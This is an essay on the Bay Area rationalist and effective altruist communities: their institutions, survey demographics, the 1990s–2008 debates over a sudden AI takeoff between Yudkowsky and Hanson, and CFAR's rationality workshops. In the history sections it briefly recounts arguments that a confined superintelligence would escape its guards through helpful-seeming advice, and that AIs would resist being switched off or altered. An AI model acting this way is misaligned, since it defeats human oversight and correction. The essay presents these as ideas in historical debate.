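# Bay Area Rationalists and Effective Altruists: How the Expectation of Superintelligence Shaped Their Ethics and Politics

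## Who the Bay Area rationalists and effective altruists are

The Bay Area rationalists and effective altruists are two overlapping communities with their American centre in Berkeley and San Francisco. The rationalists are a network around the forum LessWrong and related blogs who try to reason more accurately and act more effectively. Their movement has no connection with the rationalism of Descartes. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and then act on what they find.

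Rationalists first gathered around essays on cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judgement. Effective altruists gathered around calculations about charity, such as how many children's lives a donation for malaria nets saves. Both groups now organise much of their politics around future AI, partly because of arguments that go back to the 1990s and partly because of who lived near whom and who funded what.

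AI was part of Bay Area rationalism from the start. The LessWrong team explains on its welcome page that the site grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and that many members who wanted to improve the world became convinced long ago that AI would matter enormously. Effective altruists took up AI later, adding it to the causes they already supported. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's official introduction, covers research on AI alongside pandemic policy, the campaign against caged hens and the distribution of 500 million malaria nets.

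### Definitions and blurred edges

People on LessWrong define rationality in several ways. Under the definition the site's team calls perhaps the most canonical, a more rational person is more likely to reach accurate beliefs and, by extension, to make decisions that advance their goals. The ideal behind it is Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Members have tried to turn that ideal into a skill people can learn, with mixed success.

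Giving What We Can, which runs a pledge to donate part of one's income, defines effective altruism in *What is effective altruism?* as working out how to do the most good with limited resources, then acting on what you find. *Effective altruism in depth* adds four principles. Scope sensitivity means caring about how many are helped, and giving a project that is a hundred times more effective correspondingly more priority. Impartiality means giving no one extra weight for being nearby or similar to oneself. A "scout mindset" means looking for what is true instead of defending what one already believes. Recognising trade-offs means admitting that money spent on one cause can't go to another. These principles are hard to object to in the abstract, but people disagree when applying them, because impartiality soon extends to hens and to people who will live centuries from now.

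Writers disagree about how much the two groups overlap. The blogger Noah Smith, who has lived in the Bay Area on and off for 25 years, argues in *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture* that EA is a largely separate philosophical movement that appeals to some rationalists, and that the White House targeted the wrong group when it attacked EA over AI safety in 2026. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* groups them together under one acronym, "ERL". The 2024 LessWrong census results fall somewhere between these views. When asked whether they belonged to effective altruism, 26% of respondents answered yes, 31% "sorta" and 43% no.

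That "sorta" is typical. People who share much of the outlook but keep some distance call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "EA-adjacent", and others hold the same views and work in the same offices but refuse any label. Even among people who filled in a LessWrong census, only 45% said plainly that they were members of the community, and 12% said they were not.

The Bay Area rationalists and effective altruists are probably best described as a milieu, people who share texts, employers, houses, funders and friends but have no membership roll. Some are closely involved, while others have only loose ties. In the same census, 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays from 2006 to 2009. About one in eight had definitely found a job or an employee through the community, and 9% had dated someone they met there, but 65% did not go to meetups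 at all.

Because these communities have no membership list, it is hard to say who belongs to them. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation from 2026, infers ties from forum accounts, past jobs and the sources of grants. These records show contact, but they are weak evidence of what a person believes and even weaker evidence of coordination, because the communities are so small that nearly every member has worked for, or taken money from, another.

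### The main institutions

Eight organisations and places come up again and again in the history of the two communities.

- LessWrong is the rationalists' main forum. Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009 and seeded it, according to the EA Forum, with his posts from Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had written since November 2006.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, works on the dangers of advanced AI.
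- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques in workshops that last several days.
- Lighthaven is a conference venue in Berkeley that rationalists designed and run.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA's conferences and its online forum, and supports hundreds of local groups.
- GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. *Effective altruism in depth* credits it with guiding more than $2 billion from over 150,000 donors.
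- 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that help with pressing problems.
- Coefficient Giving, which bore the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the movement's largest grantmaker.

Money from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, links several of them. The couple set up the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). By its own count, it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, working closely with Good Ventures for most of that time (Coefficient Giving 2025). Other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Reliance on a single source is therefore easing, but for a decade many careers in this community depended on the decisions of a few grantmakers.

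### How Berkeley and San Francisco became the hub

Both communities began outside the Bay Area. Rationalists met on the internet, and scholars at Oxford gave effective altruism its first formal statement. Organisations moved to California one at a time, and the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *The SF Bay Area*, last edited in 2020, lists the dates. The Singularity Institute came in February 2005, hoping for closer contact with donors and collaborators. The people most worried about AI were already in the region when GiveWell, the leading charity evaluator, completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. 80,000 Hours, the main careers adviser, announced its move in May 2016, spent that summer in the Bay Area and had visas for its whole team by April 2017.

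Individuals followed, and many settled within walking distance of each other. Scott Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex), the best-known rationalist blog after LessWrong. In July 2017 he described Ward Street in Berkeley as fast becoming the centre of the local scene, and advertised a three-bedroom house there for $4,100 a month.

Members of these communities had a long-running argument about whether people ought to move to the Bay Area. The Alignment Forum entry cites a 2017 CFAR report which found that having moved there because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors that a participant's "expected impact" had risen. This is limited evidence for the benefits of moving, because CFAR was assessing its own alumni and those who moved were presumably the ones who already had a job or a project waiting. The same entry quotes newcomers who found a few well-connected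 people with no time to spare and a lot of loneliness among those around them.

An organiser of rationalist meetups in Boston, who also works on events at Lighthaven, argues in *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* (2025) that visitors mistake their love of a conference for love of the city, then move and find that half the people they liked live in Austin, Seattle or New York. The organiser concedes that Berkeley has more LessWrong-style rationalists than anywhere else in the world. In *Berkeley Meetup This Tuesday*, Alexander announced a gathering at Lighthaven and said it was usually his blog's biggest meetup.

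The community is now also close to the companies building AI. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic in a park beside San Francisco Bay, where a couple of dozen people from AI startups, large technology firms, nonprofits and protest groups discussed slowing AI down. The guests agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed on nearly everything else. Dony Christie, a community organiser, picked the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. One guest, Matthew Khoriaty, had turned down an engineering job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 for an AI safety fellowship that paid a third as much. Another, Elliot Callender, had spent more than a month protesting in front of OpenAI.

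Effective altruism's largest hub, though, is London, where 6.7% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey lived, compared with 5.7% in the Bay Area, 3.8% in Washington and 3.3% in New York. Most respondents lived outside the major hubs. 80,000 Hours moved back to Britain in 2019. Oxford's community is small, but an unusually high 72% of respondents there put themselves in the highest category of engagement with EA. Washington's share has grown since the early surveys, which the analysts tentatively link to policy work. Respondents in Britain rated AI risk higher as a cause than those in the United States did, which suggests that Californian tech culture alone does not explain the worry. People also move between these places. Talking Points Memo noted that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from an AI company helped to set off the public alarm of autumn 2026, spent formative years in London's rationalist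 scene before moving to America.

### What the two surveys measure

Most statistics about the communities come from two questionnaires, both of which include questions about politics. The EA Survey began in 2014 and is now run by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Survey*. Scott Alexander started the LessWrong census, a volunteer effort that others have continued, according to *The LessWrong Community Census*.

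| | EA Survey 2024 | Unofficial LessWrong census 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 279 |
| Men | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Women | 26.3% | 11.7% |
| White | 75.0% | 77.9% (non-Hispanic) |
| Median age | 31 | 31 |
| Living in the United States | 34.4% | 49.3% |
| Living in the Bay Area | 5.7% | no figure |

The figures for men and women here are based on how respondents described their gender. The census is often cited as showing that 91.6% of respondents were male, but that figure refers to sex assigned at birth, and about 5% of respondents were transgender women. When both groups are measured the same way, rationalists are still much more male than effective altruists.

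About 58% of the census respondents worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. Only 20% preferred polyamory, though press accounts dwell on it. Among effective altruists who named a university, almost 80% had attended one ranked in the world's top 200. A quarter of EA respondents were vegan and another fifth vegetarian. Their median age was 25 in 2014 and has risen since.

Neither sample is random. Respondents saw the link and chose to answer, and nobody knows the true make-up of either population, so no one can correct for who didn't respond. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are missing. In the LessWrong census, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the site's front page, which its organiser took as an obvious sign that the keenest users had responded. Census turnout also varies widely, from 3,083 people in 2016 to 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. The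 organiser attributed the latest fall partly to a busy December with less publicity.

The yearly survey of Alexander's blog readers is a larger alternative, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the census organiser, treats either readership as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community. However, many people subscribe to a popular blog without joining the community around it.

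Most importantly, neither questionnaire is a survey of the Bay Area. Bay Area respondents made up 5.7% of the EA sample, or about 120 people at most, and the published census results are not broken down by city. Claims about what "Bay Area rationalists" think are usually based on worldwide samples or on personally knowing some of them.

### The moral vocabulary

Consequentialism is the family of moral views that judge acts by their outcomes. Utilitarianism is the consequentialist view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone impartially. Other consequentialists might also value equality or knowledge for its own sake. In the LessWrong census, 62% leaned towards consequentialism, 15% towards virtue ethics and 8% towards deontology. Virtue ethics starts from good character, while deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when they would bring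 about more good.

Effective altruism does not officially require any of these. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that the definition is not meant to describe a fundamental aspect of morality. *Effective altruism in depth* explicitly rejects the idea that the ends justify the means. Critics doubt that effective altruists always act in line with these positions.

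Expected value is the working tool. List the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* uses poker to explain expected value as the cash in the pot times the chance of winning. A player must also subtract the chance of losing times the money at stake. If the pot holds $100, the chance of winning is 30% and staying in costs $20, the bet's expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20, or $16.

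The same calculation can give startling answers when applied to charity. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that saving a child's life with bed nets costs about $5,500, so $1.1 million saves around 200 lives. If the same money could buy a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people, the expected value would be 10,000 lives, fifty times as many, although there would be a 99% chance that the money achieved nothing. If the true chance were one in ten thousand, the expected value would be only 100 lives, and bed nets would be the better choice. The comparison depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and much of the disagreement over AI as a charitable cause is about such probabilities.

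### The vocabulary of AI risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Covid-19 was not an existential catastrophe, even though it killed over 21 million people by the estimate in *Effective altruism in depth*. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists see extinction as even worse because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

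Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. *Effective altruism in depth* sets the more ambitious goal of AI that furthers human values. A system that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned only in the first sense. Both goals come from a fear of losing control, which would leave humans with as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. P(doom) is a half-joking name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

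How fast superintelligence might arrive is a separate question from whether it will. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in days to months. In a slow takeoff this takes years, with visible economic and political effects along the way. The usual argument for speed is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round of progress makes the next one quicker. The speed matters for politics because a slow takeoff gives voters time to see what is happening, legislators time to respond and engineers time to learn from accidents. A hard takeoff leaves no time for any of that, so safeguards have to be in place before it begins.

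## The belief in a sudden leap to superintelligence, 1996–2008

People were arguing about a hard takeoff long before LessWrong existed. The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and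 he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the end of the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer in San Diego, took the worry more seriously. He first wrote about a coming "Singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, through AI, computer networks, brain–computer links or biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Once minds greater than human ones drove progress, he argued, they would build still greater minds in less time, and the human era would end soon afterwards.

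Vinge doubted that anyone could control a superintelligent machine. He argued that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its guards would eventually escape by giving them advice that seemed helpful. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it weaker, so competitors would build more dangerous machines without such rules. Laws against building superintelligent machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. He accepted that the Singularity might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if engineers failed to automate the design of ever more complex hardware.

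### The mailing lists

Vinge's readers gathered on the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, and many were libertarians. Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity on the list for two weeks in September. Vinge replied, distinguishing a "hard takeoff" from a "soft takeoff" and putting a very hard one at the top of his list of likely outcomes.

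Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19 and had taught himself instead of going to high school, was the most confident voice on the list. Hanson quoted his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, first written in 1996, as the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen. Yudkowsky assumed that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, then supposed that computers as able as humans take over the engineering. Their first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite speed.

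Hanson replied that the number of people doing research on computer hardware had grown over half a century, but the doubling time had not shrunk to match. He added that nobody would expect it to halve if the number of researchers doubled the next year. Another member, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this feedback loop had produced only exponential growth.

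Yudkowsky replied that the passage was an illustration and left out the important part, which was better thinking rather than faster thinking. He added that with a Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a human brain, he could have a superhuman mind running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He did not say what goals this mind would have.

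### Yudkowsky's reversal

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the creation of AI. He also ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. By 2005, when the institute moved to California, its main work had shifted to the dangers of AI.

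In a series of autobiographical posts in autumn 2008, Yudkowsky described how his views had changed. As a teenager, he had assumed that a mind much smarter than a human's would work out what was right and do it, so the sooner someone built one, the better. He later came to think that a machine's aims depend on how its makers build it, and that greater intelligence does not correct them. He concluded that his earlier plan might have killed everyone if it had worked. He was the leading figure at an institute funded by donations, so these posts are not a neutral source for his motives, but his posts from 1998 confirm that he held the earlier view.

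From then on he worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose final aims are good for humanity. In 2004 he proposed building a machine to pursue what people would want if they knew more and were morally better. He still expected a sudden leap to superintelligence. This had once made him want to hurry, but he now thought the problem of aims had to be solved before anyone succeeded, because a sudden leap would leave no chance for a second attempt.

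That belief is also part of why the rationalist community exists. Yudkowsky wrote his essays on reasoning to prepare for the argument about AI, which he had in mind throughout. When Hanson drew him into a debate about AI on their shared blog in June 2008, he complained that the subject had come up before he had published the posts it relied on. In a March 2009 LessWrong post, he wrote that he had spent years bogged down in arguing his cause directly before he turned to creating rationalists. Many readers, though, came for the essays on bias and never cared about AI.

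### The argument step by step

By 2008 the case for alarm had five steps.

1. AI research is intellectual work, so a machine that can do it as well as its makers can improve its own design.
2. Each improvement makes the machine better at finding the next one. Human scientists have no such loop, because they can't rewrite their own brains.
3. Intelligence is skill at reaching aims, and great skill can serve almost any aim. A brilliant machine need not care about people.
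4. Almost any aim gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off or altering it, since both help it finish the job. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this point in 2008.
5. If the gains come fast enough, no rival can check the first system to take off, and its aims settle what happens to everyone else.

The claims about a machine's aims don't depend on how fast AI improves. A machine with bad aims would be dangerous even if progress were slow, but it would have rivals of similar strength. Only a rapid leap would let one system decide the outcome. The claim that skill can serve any aim means only that a capable machine could have terrible aims, and leaves open how likely its makers are to produce one. Yudkowsky thought it very likely, and complained that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when they should have been asking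 how well-meaning projects go wrong by default.

### A toy model

One equation shows what the argument about speed turns on:

dI/dt = cIᵏ

Here *I* is the machine's ability at AI research, *t* is time and *c* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *k* measures how strongly current ability speeds up further gains. In the table, ability starts at 1 and *c* is 1.

| Time | k = 2: I = 1/(1 − t) | k = 1: I = eᵗ | k = 0.5: I = (1 + t/2)² |
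|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.46 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.69 | 2.24 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.72 | 2.25 |
| 10 | no value | 22,026 | 36 |

The three curves look much alike for most of the first half-unit of time, but then the first rises much faster than the other two. Any *k* above 1 gives infinite ability at time 1/(k − 1), so a *k* of 1.1 gets there at time 10. A real machine's ability would grow only until it hit some limit the equation leaves out. When *k* is exactly 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, like money at compound interest. When *k* is below 1, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

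Yudkowsky's 1996 argument corresponds to a *k* of 2. Faster computers do more research per year, and each piece of research raises their speed by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of their speed. Hanson's objection is in effect that the true *k* is much lower. Falling chip prices don't settle whether returns were rising, because manufacturers were also expanding production exponentially, as *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out. In a range of industries, production doubled faster than costs halved. On those figures, progress sped up because people put in more effort, which is compatible with each unit of effort achieving less.

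The model leaves out things that slow progress. Experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, factories have to make the chips, and the slowest stage limits the whole process. If half of all research time is spent waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace. The model also leaves out things that could speed progress up, such as a machine suddenly getting a thousand times more hardware. In 2008 nobody could measure how much AI speeds up AI research, because the systems to measure didn't yet exist.

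### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The fullest argument over this took place on Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" imitates the sound of something taking off and refers to an AI's sudden leap in intelligence.

Haggstrom (2013) compares Hanson with Yudkowsky and notes that Hanson expected engineers to copy human brains into software, which would transform the labour market and the economy. Hanson guessed that the world economy would then double every week to every month, instead of about every 16 years as it does now. But he denied that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. As he summarised Yudkowsky's view, a single AI could go within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take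 over the world, mostly by working on itself.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff plan to use their tools to improve their tools until they can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor, then compared UberTool to a real case. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals in San Francisco hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse most of them had seen. Despite this large head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small insights accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

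Hanson's broader evidence came from economic history. Growth had sped up sharply three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Farmers and industrialists displaced others, but the gains spread much more widely than in the earliest transitions of life. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked between competitors. He expected AI builders to trade with and copy each other too.

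Yudkowsky thought that history was a poor guide to self-improving AI because the processes behind past improvements had themselves stayed much the same. Natural selection produced cats and beavers, which did not change how it worked, and humans developed science with much the same brains as the first farmers. A self-improving AI would be the first case in which the thing making the improvements could itself be improved at every level. He compared drawing conclusions from past growth to predicting how a bird will fly outside the atmosphere.

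Yudkowsky cited chimpanzees as evidence that small changes in a mind can have huge effects. They share about 95% of human DNA and have brains a quarter the size of a human's, yet four chimpanzees together do not equal one human. Evolution took around five million years to enlarge the hominid brain fivefold, while an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. He wrote that a week, though short to a person, gives such a processor time for about 10¹⁵ sequential steps.

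He also argued that the leap would be local, because AI systems of different design could not exchange what they had learned and an improvement to one program's code was of little use to another. An AI would therefore gain far more from changing itself than from trading with other AIs. He compared this self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile. Each improvement triggers further improvements, and once it triggers more than one on average, the process sustains itself. (He also called this average *k*, but it is different from the exponent above.) Smooth growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

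This last claim seems too strong. In the toy model, every *k* between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither fizzles out nor explodes, and that is a wide range. Yudkowsky's best reply is that real progress would be bumpy, with sudden gains in hardware or insight that no single exponent describes. He accepted that this limited what he could predict. He said that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, and he stuck to qualitative forecasts.

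Hanson objected that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the great accelerations in history should coincide with them. But the acceleration that came with farming was about as large as the others, and writing can't have caused it, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into his scheme, and admitted that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson then asked, in what was probably his best question, why anyone should fear a future change of this kind if past ones had not produced the accelerations. Yudkowsky replied that full self-modification has no precedent, an answer that no historical evidence can test.

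### What stayed unresolved

Much of the later exchange was about how to argue. Hanson distrusted concepts invented for a distant event and never tested on familiar ones. He wanted to rely on models of growth that economists had spent decades testing. Yudkowsky objected that these models ignored the inner workings of minds and treated them all as roughly human, able to become cheaper and more numerous but never faster or cleverer. He thought this assumed away the question. They discussed asking an economist who worked on intelligence and growth to referee, though Yudkowsky worried that Hanson might already have won the economist over. By December both were worn out, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would finish.

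They also disagreed about politics. Hanson thought that existing law and property rights could protect humans in an economy run largely by AIs, because the AIs would need the same laws to protect themselves from each other. He described the plan to build a single Friendly AI as a form of "total war" that was harmful even to discuss. If Yudkowsky was right about the leap, courts and markets would matter little, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the values of the first machine. How fast people expect AI to improve therefore affects whether they trust institutions or a small team of careful programmers.

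Yudkowsky said that one outcome that would count against his view was developers using large amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI understood too little of its own workings to improve itself. The chatbots of the early 2020s fit that description fairly well. They fit Hanson's forecast less well, at least as Yudkowsky summarised it, because that forecast was for many specialised systems and the companies built general ones. Yudkowsky later said that AI had scaled and generalised faster and earlier than the picture he had defended in 2008.

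Yudkowsky tried to put the dispute on a more formal footing in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a 93-page report that he presented as a more coherent successor to the debate. Its central quantity, which he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, is how much extra ability a mind gains when it uses its existing ability to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and whether it can use that gain to improve itself again. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which assumptions history would rule out, using evidence such as chess programs and human evolution. He also argued that brains grew over evolutionary time because better wiring made extra size more worthwhile, so the growth seen in the fossil record doesn't directly show how much intelligence a bigger brain adds. The report is more careful than the blog posts, but it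 is a programme for measuring returns and contains no agreed value for them.

A writer at Econlib sided with Hanson on how superintelligence would arrive, if it ever did, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and neither changed the other's mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson still held that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. Shapira and Hanson revisited the arguments in light of recent progress in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (Shapira, 2024). Shapira's P(doom) was about 50%, and Hanson's was below 1%.

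## Rationality as self-improvement, 2006–2016

Yudkowsky hoped his essays would prepare people for the argument about AI, which he thought they would not judge well until they reasoned better in general. Someone who hears "dangerous AI" and pictures a robot from a film, for example, is judging the film instead of the argument. Psychologists had been cataloguing such errors since the 1970s. People find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true, and they care little more about a million deaths than about a thousand.

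This plan was awkward because Yudkowsky already had a view on what a good reasoner would conclude about AI. He and later teachers could easily take a student's agreement with that view as proof that the teaching had worked.

### Essays, a forum and a Harry Potter story

For more than two years Yudkowsky posted almost daily on Overcoming Bias. The posts that became the Sequences cover probability, evolution, quantum physics, the meaning of words and ethics, and his institute published them as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. Throughout them, he argued that a belief should help you predict what you will see, and that a belief no observation could count against predicts nothing. He treated confusion as a warning that either your picture of the world or the story you have just heard is false. He also observed that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim but whether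 they *must* believe an unwelcome one, and that it takes effort to hold both to the same standard. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer", he told readers to keep party politics out of their examples. Yudkowsky borrowed much of the psychology from academic researchers, and added the insistence that readers could do something about the errors it described.

Once LessWrong opened in 2009, readers could write posts too and vote on each other's. The site was committed to open argument, but in July 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a post by a user called Roko, which suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and failed to help build it. He acted partly out of concern for distressed readers, and he banned the topic for five years, which made the idea famous.

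Yudkowsky's most effective piece of outreach was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction he published chapter by chapter from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry grows up with a scientist for a stepfather and arrives at Hogwarts wanting to run experiments on magic. The errors described in Yudkowsky's essays drive the plot, and he used chapter notes to direct readers to LessWrong. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 21.9% of respondents had found the site through the story, more than through any other route. Among those who had joined within the past year, nine had come through Scott Alexander's blog and eight through the story.

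### The core practices

**Updating on evidence.** In the standard exercise, 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Many people say about 80%. Counting gives a different answer. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy women, about 950 test positive as well. So 80 of roughly 1,030 positive results are real:

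0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%

A positive result is still strong evidence, because it is about 8.3 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without (80% divided by 9.6%). It raises the probability of cancer nearly eightfold, from a very low start. A second positive result, if its errors were independent of the first, would raise the probability to about 41%.

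Outside medicine, people rarely know the detection rate, and the numbers they put into the formula are guesses. The useful habit is probably asking how likely they would be to see the same evidence if they were wrong.

**Calibration.** A person is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. People practise by writing down predictions with probabilities and checking them later. They can grade the results with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who admits ignorance by saying 50% every time always scores 0.25. Someone who says 90% about ten claims scores 0.09 if nine of them are true, but 0.41 if only five are, which is much worse than saying 50% each time.

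**Betting.** To bet, people have to say exactly what they disagree about. Suppose Ana thinks a new railway line has an 80% chance of opening this year and Ben thinks 40%. Ana pays Ben 60 cents, and Ben agrees to pay her a dollar if the line opens. Each expects to gain 20 cents on average, so both should want the bet. If one of them hesitates, that person may not fully believe the probability they stated.

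A **trigger-action plan** attaches a specific action to a specific event that is hard to miss, such as "when I hang up my coat, I put my keys in the bowl." "When I feel stressed, I'll relax" fails because stress is easy to miss and "relax" isn't a specific action. Psychologists had studied the method for years under the name "implementation intentions".

In **goal factoring**, a person lists every purpose that a regular activity serves and looks for a better way to meet each one. A man who hates his gym may find that he goes to keep fit and to see a friend. He could cycle to work and have dinner with the friend instead. Before quitting the gym, he imagines that he has already quit. If the idea bothers him, he has probably left a purpose off the list.

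In **double crux**, two people who disagree each look for a belief that would change their mind if it turned out to be false. They try to find a question that would settle the matter for both of them, and then investigate that instead. Suppose two flatmates argue over whether to buy a dishwasher. One thinks it would end the fights about dirty plates, and the other thinks nobody would load it. If both would change sides depending on whether people loaded it, they can put a plastic tub by the sink for two weeks and see who uses it. The method works less well when the disagreement has many small causes, or when one side isn't really open to changing their mind.

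### The workshops, and what they were for

Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI, Yudkowsky's AI institute. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the corporation was first called the "Feynman Foundation". It ran a week-long "minicamp" in July 2012 and reached Britain in November 2014. Workshops usually brought about 25 guests to a house for four and a half days of classes, practice in pairs and late-night conversation, at a price of $3,900. The journalist Jennifer Kahn attended one and found the techniques useful for changing her habits, but disliked the jargon, the groupthink and the lack of privacy.

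About 1,900 people came to a programme of that length or longer. Former staff still disagree in public about whether all this served rationality in general or recruitment for AI safety. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon 2025), Salamon, CFAR's president, wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help with AI risk in some other way. She added that she was frightened about AI the whole time and tended to value guests who might do good safety research, give money or spread the culture.

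The aim became official in December 2016, when Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on people working to reduce the risk from AI. A month later CFAR (2017) published *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, which described what its alumni had gone on to do in AI safety and guessed at what they would have done otherwise. This is a sensible way to measure success at recruiting, but it doesn't show whether anyone learned to reason better.

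CFAR helped run separate workshops for programmers that MIRI used as an extended job interview, and the website said so. It is harder to judge whether the ordinary workshops were also meant for recruiting, because most of the classes were about plans, habits and arguments, and many guests had come specifically to become better effective altruists.

Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who wrote CFAR's handbook, made a more serious charge in the comments on Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), alleging that some staff had agendas they did not always disclose and sometimes put ahead of participants' interests. Sabien gave no details and thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants, but still advised friends and family to stay away. Salamon answered that she had felt a duty of care towards participants and had generally told people when AI safety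 recruiting affected her dealings with them. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can check or answer an accusation without details, which seems right.

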